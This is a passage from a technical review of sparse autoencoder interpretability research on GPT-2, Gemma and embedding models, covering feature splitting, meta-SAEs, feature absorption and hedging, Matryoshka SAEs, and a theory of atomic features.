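| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of its latents' contributions, so a latent from the larger dictionary can be added to the smaller one as an extra term. Its effect on the error depends on whether the smaller dictionary already represents the same thing. Suppose an activation contains 3u, where u is a unit vector. If the smaller dictionary has no latent for u, adding one with a value of 3 removes a squared error of 9. But if the smaller dictionary already reconstructs 3u, the extra latent raises the total to 6u and creates a squared error of 9.

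Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team sorted them by the cosines between decoder directions. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose 0.7 because adding latents below that threshold tended to lower the error, while adding those above it tended to raise it.

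Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smaller first dictionary. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%.

Reconstruction latents from the larger dictionary have to replace their counterparts in the smaller one, or the resulting dictionary will represent the same information twice. Leask and colleagues linked a latent in the smaller dictionary to one in the larger whenever their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. They then swapped each connected group as a whole. For example, if one latent had split into three, they removed it and inserted all three.

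The team could move gradually from one dictionary to the next by first adding the novel latents and then making the swaps. The additions raised L0, and the swaps lowered it on average. According to the main text, the swaps also lowered the error on average, but a plot in the appendix shows that they generally raised it. The totals support the main text for the first pair of dictionaries. The error falls by 18% between 768 and 1,536 latents, and the novel latents account for a little over half of that, so the swaps together account for the rest. Many individual swaps could still have raised the error.

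The method also worked on two SAEs from Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The threshold there was a cosine similarity of 0.4, so 0.7 isn't a general boundary between old and new information.

The novel latents are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The missing information matters to GPT-2's predictions. Leask and colleagues replaced the layer's activation with either zeros or the SAE's reconstruction. Reconstructions from the smallest dictionary avoided 91.5% of the loss in predictive performance that the zeros caused, and those from the largest avoided 98.0%. Stitching cannot show whether the largest dictionary is complete, because there is no larger one to compare it with. Its remaining error could come from missing latents or imprecise ones.

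### Latents with several parents

Some of the connected groups did not fit the usual account of splitting, because one latent in the larger dictionary had a high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign of composition, in which a latent such as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, writing that features "may both split and merge" as dictionaries grow.

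The threshold of 0.7 is only just low enough to detect the simplest compositions. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, their combination has a cosine of 0.707 with each. An equal combination of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.577 with each, so the rule would count it as novel even if the smaller dictionary represented all three parts perfectly. Measuring the change in error would correct this mistake, because adding the latent to the smaller dictionary would represent the parts twice and raise the error. The labels "novel" and "reconstruction" are therefore less reliable than the measured changes in error.

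### Dictionaries of the same size

The stitching results also cast doubt on whether there is a unique dictionary, because dictionaries of different sizes represent the same activations with different latents. But Leask and colleagues found much closer agreement between SAEs of the same size, where 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The dictionary might therefore be unique once its size is fixed.

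That hope has not held up for larger dictionaries and newer training methods. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and counted a match only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

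Paulo and Belrose suggest two reasons why agreement was higher in the GPT-2 dictionaries. Those dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. The GPT-2 SAEs were also trained with an L1 penalty, while many newer SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero. The TopK SAEs depended more on their starting weights than the L1 SAEs did.

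The disagreement is smaller among the latents that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

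The unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even when their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to an arbitrary choice of axes within a region that SAEs find consistently, much as two people can describe one plane with different pairs of axes. The region may therefore be a better candidate for a canonical unit than any single latent in it.

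Leask and colleagues conclude that, since no single dictionary is best, researchers should try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. In their tests, no size was best for all eight classification datasets. Accuracy with a single latent rose and fell with dictionary size in different ways for different datasets.

### Training an SAE on a dictionary

If latents in large dictionaries are combinations, it may be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

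The best-known example comes from an earlier post by three of the same researchers, Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. One latent in the large dictionary is active on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds its direction from six meta-latents, listed here with their activation values:

| Meta-latent | Value |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
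| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The list is plausible, although relativity would be a more obvious entry than electricity. According to the post, the more specific physics terms may be too rare to have their own meta-latents. Other latents decompose in similar ways. A rugby latent breaks down into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, and activities in general. But the most frequently used meta-latent, which is active on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

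Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether such decompositions make sense in general. They gave it explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and of five candidate latents, and asked which candidate fitted best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The test is fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents and a shared topic was often enough to identify the right one. The meta-latent explanations also leaked some information about the answer, because GPT-4o-mini had written each one by summarising the latents on which that meta-latent was active, including the latent to be identified. This probably helped only a little, since the average meta-latent was active on about 85 latents.

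Meta-SAEs also help explain how latents split. In another experiment, Bart and colleagues trained one meta-SAE on all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. The dictionary of 24,576 latents had a latent for the word "talk", which activated a single meta-latent for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, that latent split into seven. Most of the seven activated the original meta-latent along with others, such as "verbs used as nouns" for "talk" as a noun, or "let's" and "regarding a topic" for phrases like "let's talk about". A split can therefore produce latents that each combine the broad latent with a qualification. Bart and colleagues add that broad latents recur across the eight dictionaries, so training a meta-SAE on all of them favors giving each broad latent its own meta-latent.

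### Giving Tokyo the language of Paris

The decompositions describe how directions relate to one another. Bart and colleagues tested whether the parts also affect GPT-2's behaviour separately by trying to change some of its knowledge about a city while keeping the rest. They adapted part of the RAVEL benchmark, which involves changing attributes of cities, and tested country, language, continent and currency. GPT-2 Small is poor at writing out such facts, so they compared the probabilities it gave to three possible answers.

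The large dictionary has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Turning the Tokyo latent off and the Paris latent on changed all four answers. For finer control, the team used meta-latents. Tokyo's direction decomposed into meta-latents for city references, Japan, names starting with T, and a spelling pattern. Paris shared the one for city references and had four others, for French place names, capital cities, features of Romance-language words, and the letters "us". The team removed Tokyo's meta-latents for city references, names starting with T, and Japan, then added the Romance-language one from Paris. GPT-2 now favoured French and the euro, but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

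In the table below, the number after each answer is its lead over the runner-up in log-probability. A lead of 1 means the answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up.

| | No edit | Paris latent replaces Tokyo latent | Edit with meta-latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan (5.8) | France (7.7) | Japan (1.0) |
| Language | Japanese (6.8) | French (3.3) | French (1.3) |
| Continent | Asia (2.4) | Europe (0.7) | Asia (1.2) |
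| Currency | Yen (3.8) | Euro (0.6) | Euro (1.8) |

The edit with meta-latents separated the attributes, though imperfectly. Japan was over 300 times as likely as France before the edit and less than three times as likely after it. All the answers were improbable. Even before the edit, the reported probability of "Japan" was about one in 70,000, so the test shows how GPT-2 ranks three candidates, not what it would write.

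The team searched every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, but achieved only four of the fifteen possible patterns of change:

- currency;
- currency and language;
- currency, language and country;
- all four attributes.

Each pattern contains the one before it. No edit changed the country without also changing the language and currency. This is weaker evidence than independent control of each attribute would have been, because edits that only moved Tokyo different distances towards Paris could produce the same sequence.

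The labels also did not reliably predict the effects. The meta-latent for Romance-language words made GPT-2 treat French as the language of Tokyo, which makes sense. But adding the meta-latent for the letters "us" made GPT-2 place Tokyo in France, which Bart and colleagues could not explain satisfactorily. They tested only a few city pairs, did not check what else the edits changed in GPT-2, and did not report whether latents from a small dictionary would have worked equally well.

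### Are the parts more basic?

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions leave out nearly half of what distinguishes those directions. The missing share may be larger for Einstein. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular and their values were the best possible, they would account for about 37% of the direction's squared length (0.31² + 0.30² + … + 0.19²), though this rough estimate ignores the meta-SAE's constant offset. Bart and colleagues write that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable.

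The Einstein latent also shows that a decomposable latent need not be redundant. No latent in the dictionary of 3,072 latents had a cosine above 0.39 with the Einstein direction, so by the rule for GPT-2, the Einstein latent is novel relative to that dictionary, even though the meta-SAE finds recognisable parts in it.

Those nearest latents, which include ones for scientists, prominent figures, Germany and astronomical terms, are strikingly similar to the meta-latents. Leask and colleagues tested the resemblance by replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder. The meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse, which supports their view that the latents of large dictionaries are combinations of those in small ones. However, this isn't evidence that meta-latents are more basic than the latents of a small SAE. Bart and colleagues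 say they would not be surprised if the two were equally atomic, and they don't claim to have found the "true" atoms of the network's computation.

The same resemblance fits the original conjecture, in which small dictionaries summarise the true features of large ones. If a hundred features were each a genuine unit of the network, and their directions all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, a single meta-latent along their average would explain about half the squared length of each. A researcher might label it "scientist" and conclude that the Einstein and Newton features contain it, even if no step of the network used "scientist" separately. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that related features cluster like this because features with similar effects on the output need similar directions.

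A reader of the post raised much the same objection, suggesting that a smaller, lossy meta-SAE might split even the latents of an ideal dictionary into parts. One of the team replied that those latents would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or even desirable. The disagreement is about what counts as "atomic". If atoms must have unrelated directions, the meta-SAE results show that many GPT-2 latents are not atoms. But if an atom only has to be a variable that the network uses as a unit, latents with similar directions can still be atoms.

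Penalizing decomposable latents during training does not settle which definition is better. *MetaSAEs* reports that the penalty raised the average interpretability score on GPT-2 Large only from 0.230 to 0.248. In one case, separate latents for "excessively" and "also" replaced a latent for the word "too". This removed an ambiguity by making the latents narrower, whereas breaking an Einstein latent down into "German" and "scientist" produces broader ones. *MetaSAEs* also acknowledges that an Einstein latent may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

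Bart and colleagues compare the problem to a dispute in philosophy about the structure of concepts. On the containment model, a complex concept has simpler concepts as its parts. On the inferential model, the complex concept and the simpler ones are linked by a disposition to infer one from the other. GPT-2 could hold "German" as a separate variable whenever it processes Einstein's name, or it could hold a single Einstein variable from which later layers compute that he was German. The Einstein latent could have the same decoder direction in both cases, so a meta-SAE, which is trained only on decoder directions, cannot distinguish them.

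## First letters of words: general latents with holes in them

It is hard to tell when a "scientist" latent misses passages, because nobody can list every passage on which it should be active. Spelling avoids this problem, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. A language model also has to learn spelling, because it receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters, and its input does not directly show that "short" starts with S.

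In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test hundreds of SAEs. Most came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and were trained on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it.

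For every letter, one latent or a few clearly stood out, but no SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents were usually right when active but missed many words that started with their letter. In SAEs with a high L0, they detected more of those words but were also active on words that started with other letters.

### A latent that misses "short"

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that fall on S-words with the share of S-words that activate it, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and that Gemma can spell. Latent 1085 activates instead, and a reader would label that latent, from its activity, as the word "short".

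Latent 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues ablated latents, setting each to zero and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it.

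This is evidence that Gemma reads the S of "short" from much the same direction as the S of other words, and that the exception exists only in the dictionary. The shared direction is therefore a better candidate for a basic unit of Gemma's computation than either latent.

The team called this failure "feature absorption". It differs from an ordinary split, such as the separate latents they found for uppercase "L" and lowercase "l". A reader can see the rule behind that split, but couldn't tell from the label "starts with S" that "short" is an exception.

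To count such cases, the team first identified the main latents for each letter, allowing for ordinary splits. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if ablating one other latent had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and if that latent's direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

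The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including its own SAEs for the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it can be very high. For example, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a rate of 0.49 in an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

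Chanin and colleagues believe their measure underestimates absorption. It misses words for which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. A later version, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), uses geometry instead of ablation. It counts a word as fully absorbed if the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This version works at any layer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the latent.

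The holes may also make a model harder to control. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong first letter of a word by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, the edit had substantial success on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since turning off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing.

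### Why the loss favours a hole

The cause is easiest to see with two features, one of which implies the other. Let the perpendicular unit vectors a and d represent "animal" and "dog". Every dog is an animal, so the activation x is a + d for dogs and a for other animals. The obvious dictionary has one latent along a and another along d, and both are active on dogs.

Chanin and colleagues compare this dictionary with a family of alternatives, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

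| Latent | Activation value | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | ReLU((a − δd)·x) | a |
| "Dog" | ReLU(d·x) | d + δa |

On a cat, x = a, so the latents have values of 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is a. On a dog, x = a + d, so the values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the L1 on a dog is 2 − δ. Raising δ therefore lowers the loss until, at δ = 1, the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs, leaving one active latent instead of two.

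This calculation allows the "dog" direction to grow longer than one, which SAE training usually prevents. If the direction has a fixed length of one, the "dog" latent needs a value of √(1 + δ²), and the L1 on a dog is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41. The conclusion is therefore the same.

At δ = 1, the "animal" latent is active for animals except dogs. Someone who looked at its most active passages would see cats and horses and label it "animal", which is wrong for dogs. Checking the decoder direction would not reveal the error, because the exception is in the encoder and the decoder direction is still a, the correct direction for "animal".

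Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in training. They used four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed dictionary.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, which corrected the proportions of the two features. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value on inputs with both features fell only from 1 to 0.67. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the largest activation values across a batch of inputs.

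### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but a dictionary with too few latents can mix features that occur together into a single latent. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with one latent and two perpendicular features. The first feature is present on 25% of inputs. The second is present on a fifth of those inputs and on no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but it contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

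We can explain the result with a short calculation that ignores the penalty and the offsets. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has no error when that feature occurs alone and a squared error of 1 when both features occur. Tilting the latent to include 0.24 of the second feature raises the error on the first feature alone to 0.05 but lowers the error on the pair to 0.55. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, even though the first feature occurs alone four times as often as the pair.

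The paper calls this "feature hedging". Unlike absorption, it affects both the encoder and the decoder and requires only a correlation between the features. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty sometimes helps when the features merely tend to occur together, but not when one implies the other or when they tend not to occur together.

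To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to existing SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The team subtracted the change expected from random directions and found much more hedging in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, though there was still some in dictionaries with 65,536. In one case, the new latent was for stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to them.

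Allowing too few active latents has a similar effect even when the dictionary is large enough, as with the SAE whose L0 of 1.8 was slightly below the correct value of 2. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested an L0 that was too high. Their data had 50 features and a correct L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features together but learned many latents correctly, while an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. They warn that a low L0 could put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry because the two rarely occur together.

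Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the overlap between latents' directions and arbitrary activations, since a latent for a single feature should overlap little with most inputs. They estimated an L0 of around 200 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Small groups of latents also classified text best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

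But there may be no single correct L0. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope did best with an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the best value varied between letters. Shi and colleagues also cite tests on synthetic data in which the most accurate directions and the most accurate activity came from different L0s.

### What perfect training would leave in place

Absorption would occur even if training found the best dictionary under the L1 loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that any optimum of this loss must meet, even if the encoder could assign any activation values. Under those conditions, no latent is active only when another is active. A "dog" latent would be active only when a complete "animal" latent was, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both.

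The loss also favours hedging and the mixing caused by a low L0, but only when the dictionary size or L0 is fixed. With a high L0, the correct dictionary for the toy data with 50 features would have no reconstruction error, so the loss does not penalise it, but other dictionaries can do equally well.

| Distortion | When the loss favours it | Would perfect training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | One feature implies another | No |
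| Hedging | Correlated features outnumber the latents | Only with a larger dictionary |
| Mixing from a low L0 | More correlated features are present than latents may be active | Only with a higher L0 |

A strong enough penalty can also eliminate the specific latents and leave only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here it is the specific latents that disappear. In their model, "fruit" has a direction v of length one, and each kind of fruit has the direction v + αr, where r is a direction of its own and α sets how distinctive it is. If k kinds are present, separate latents reconstruct them exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. It is therefore cheaper when

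λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three kinds present and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs for 16 combinations of settings, and the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of them. They also found the predicted pattern in the decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. But adding a specific direction to Pythia's activations changed its output by the same median amount as adding the general one, so this intervention did not identify the general direction as the unit that Pythia uses.

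In a harder test, trained SAEs did not come close to the theoretical optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated 64-dimensional activations from 256 features arranged in 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the second feature could occur only with the first, more general one. Plascencia varied the proportion of nested pairs, the penalty and the dictionary size to map where SAEs would recover the features and where they would merge nested ones. In theory, the best dictionary for a single nested pair is the absorbed dictionary, which has one direction for the general feature and another for the sum of the two features.

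None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common procedure, gave the same result. All the SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true proportion of features active. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and recovery required 0.95. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

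Varying the proportion of nested pairs had little effect, but nesting also made the second feature in each pair much rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity. The result may also depend on the plain ReLU encoder, the L1 penalty and the number of features active at once, which was roughly eight, more than in many toy models. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite data or the course of training explains the gap between theory and practice. Until researchers know, a proof about the best possible dictionary is weak evidence about the one that training produces.

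### Nested dictionaries and their costs

Since better training cannot remove absorption, the main repairs change the loss. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the results for all these groups:

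L = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty.

In the animal example, suppose that the inner dictionary contains only the "animal" latent and that λ is 0.3. If this latent does not fire on a dog, the L1 falls from 2 to 1.41 in the full dictionary and from 1 to 0 in the inner one, which lowers the total sparsity penalty by about 0.48. But the inner dictionary then reconstructs nothing, so its squared error rises from 1 to 2, and the hole now increases the total loss.

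Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on Lily or Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general female latent that was still active on both. This restores the expected hierarchy, but the activity alone does not show that later layers use "female" as one variable.

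On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the team compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Both types had an L0 of 40:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better in tests that removed one concept while leaving others intact. Training them with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

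A less obvious drawback is hedging, which occurs because the inner dictionaries are small. An inner "animal" latent that is active on a dog still leaves an error of 1, which training can reduce by mixing some of the "dog" direction into the latent. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some "dog" to the "animal" latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel with the right weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. Reduced weights also improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B, but one weight cannot always balance the two effects for every feature.

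Results for these repairs are mixed on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features, most of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the true features best, though not perfectly. Shi and colleagues cite a different synthetic test, with constant firing rates, in which TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka SAEs only 0.03%. The benefit of nesting therefore seems to depend on how the features are distributed, which nobody knows for a language model.

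Another design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, selects its latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that it learned a toy hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct, but that neither design identifies which latent is the parent of which. In *SynthSAEBench*, the Matching Pursuit SAE used the overlap between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the features themselves.

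Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka SAEs still contain redundant latents and vary between training runs. They repeatedly trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each time keeping the encoder directions of the general latents with the greatest estimated effect on the model's next-word predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained, and SAEs built around them improved on several benchmark scores. Unlike the nested loss, this selection takes account of what the network does with its activations, but a latent can influence predictions without being a basic unit of the network's computation.

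## Text-embedding dictionaries up to 131,072 latents: the case for stable atoms

Dictionaries of different sizes divide concepts differently, and some of their general latents miss cases they should cover. A single set of true features could still underlie them all if each dictionary recovers only part of it. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues made the most developed case for this view. They postulate that such a set exists, prove what dictionaries of different sizes should share if it does, and test these predictions on two recent text-embedding models. An embedding model turns a whole text, such as a question or a paragraph, into one vector, called its embedding. Search systems use these vectors to find texts with similar meanings.

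### The most economical description

If f(x) is the embedding of a text x, the postulate is

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of the matrix A are M fixed directions, and the list z(x) gives the strength of each of M features in the text. This is the sum of features that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, with two added conditions. At most K features are present in any text, and their strengths are never negative. In addition, for any list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the length of Av must be at least γ times the length of v, where γ is a fixed positive number. Two different lists with at most K non-zero entries each differ in at most 2K places, so they can't produce the same embedding. Therefore z(x) can in principle be recovered from f(x), even if M is far larger than the number of dimensions.

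Peng and colleagues call the M features atoms and compare A and z to a vocabulary for describing scenes. M is the number of words in the vocabulary, and K is the description length, the largest number of words any scene needs.

Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely. Take any rival dictionary that reproduces every embedding exactly and also keeps different lists apart:

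- Its description length is at least K.
- If it has fewer than M entries, its description length is at least 2K.
- If it has M entries and a description length of K, it is the atomic dictionary, except perhaps for the order of the entries.

The theorem is easiest to see when K is 1. Each embedding is then a single atom at some strength, so the embeddings lie on M different lines through the origin. A dictionary with M − 1 directions can cover at most M − 1 of those lines, so at least one atom requires two or more entries. When K is larger, the embeddings made from any K atoms fill a K-dimensional space. Another dictionary that uses k entries at a time can cover only finitely many k-dimensional spaces. Finitely many smaller spaces can't fill a larger one, so k can't be below K. The result about 2K needs a longer argument that pairs the entries of the two dictionaries. The team checked its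 proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

A dictionary of four combinations described the coloured shapes exactly with one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shapes don't meet its assumption. Blue and red never occurred together, and colour and shape had equal strengths, so all the blue squares lay on one line. When the strengths vary independently, the blue squares spread out over part of a plane, and one "blue square" latent can't reproduce them exactly. An SAE may still learn that latent, but the theorem covers only exact dictionaries.

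In this theory, a feature is atomic if it belongs to the most economical exact dictionary, and its direction may still overlap with those of other atoms. "Einstein" and "scientist" could therefore both be atoms, even if a meta-SAE can break the Einstein direction into recognisable parts.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion this strong could count as evidence against the postulate. If SAEs of different sizes, or from different training runs, learn different latents, perhaps there are no atoms. They respond with a second theorem about dictionaries that are too small and only approximate.

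### Why a small dictionary should contain real atoms

Suppose a dictionary has m entries, fewer than M, and may use K of them at a time. Let p be the share of texts that contain a given atom, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. If the dictionary's squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it must contain a close match for every atom with

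p ≥ C·T(m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the threshold, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that atoms' strengths vary freely.

They explain the idea with an example of someone who looks out of a window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take a second invented word, as in "nosidewalk sidewalktree". "Tree" and "sidewalk" are also only two words, and they describe the lone tree in one word, so there is pressure to adopt them instead.

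The strength of that pressure depends on how one counts words. The invented vocabulary uses one word for the usual view and two for a lone tree, while the reverse is true of the ordinary vocabulary. The invented vocabulary therefore uses fewer words on average if the usual view is more common than the lone tree. An L1 penalty creates a similar pressure to invent combinations. Peng and colleagues instead count the most words that any scene needs, and they use TopK SAEs, which allow at most k active latents. Using fewer than k brings no benefit, so the pressure to invent combinations is weaker, provided k is high enough.

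The guarantee is weak, covering a smaller share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. If the i-th most common atom has a prevalence proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. With α = 2, a dictionary 256 times as large is guaranteed to recover only 16 times as many atoms. SAEs did much better than the guarantee in simulations with 4,096 atoms, eight of them present at a time. At α = 1.6 and the correct k, about 95% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one. Plascencia's SAEs had recovered almost none of 256 synthetic features, but they used an L1 penalty, so the training method may matter a great deal.

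The recovery principle excludes hierarchies, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where the parent is present whenever a child is. A large enough dictionary should have a latent for each of the three, active on nearly the right texts. The directions are no longer unique, though. If a and d are the directions for "animal" and "dog", with strengths s and t, then for any λ of zero or more

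sa + td = (s + λt)a + t(d − λa)

Both sides use two entries, which are active on the same texts. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which subtracts some of the dog's strength from the "animal" latent. The theorem rules this out with the assumption that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, because the "animal" latent would then need a negative activation.

### Testing the predictions on two embedding models

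The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both.
3. Large dictionaries should recover parents and children together.

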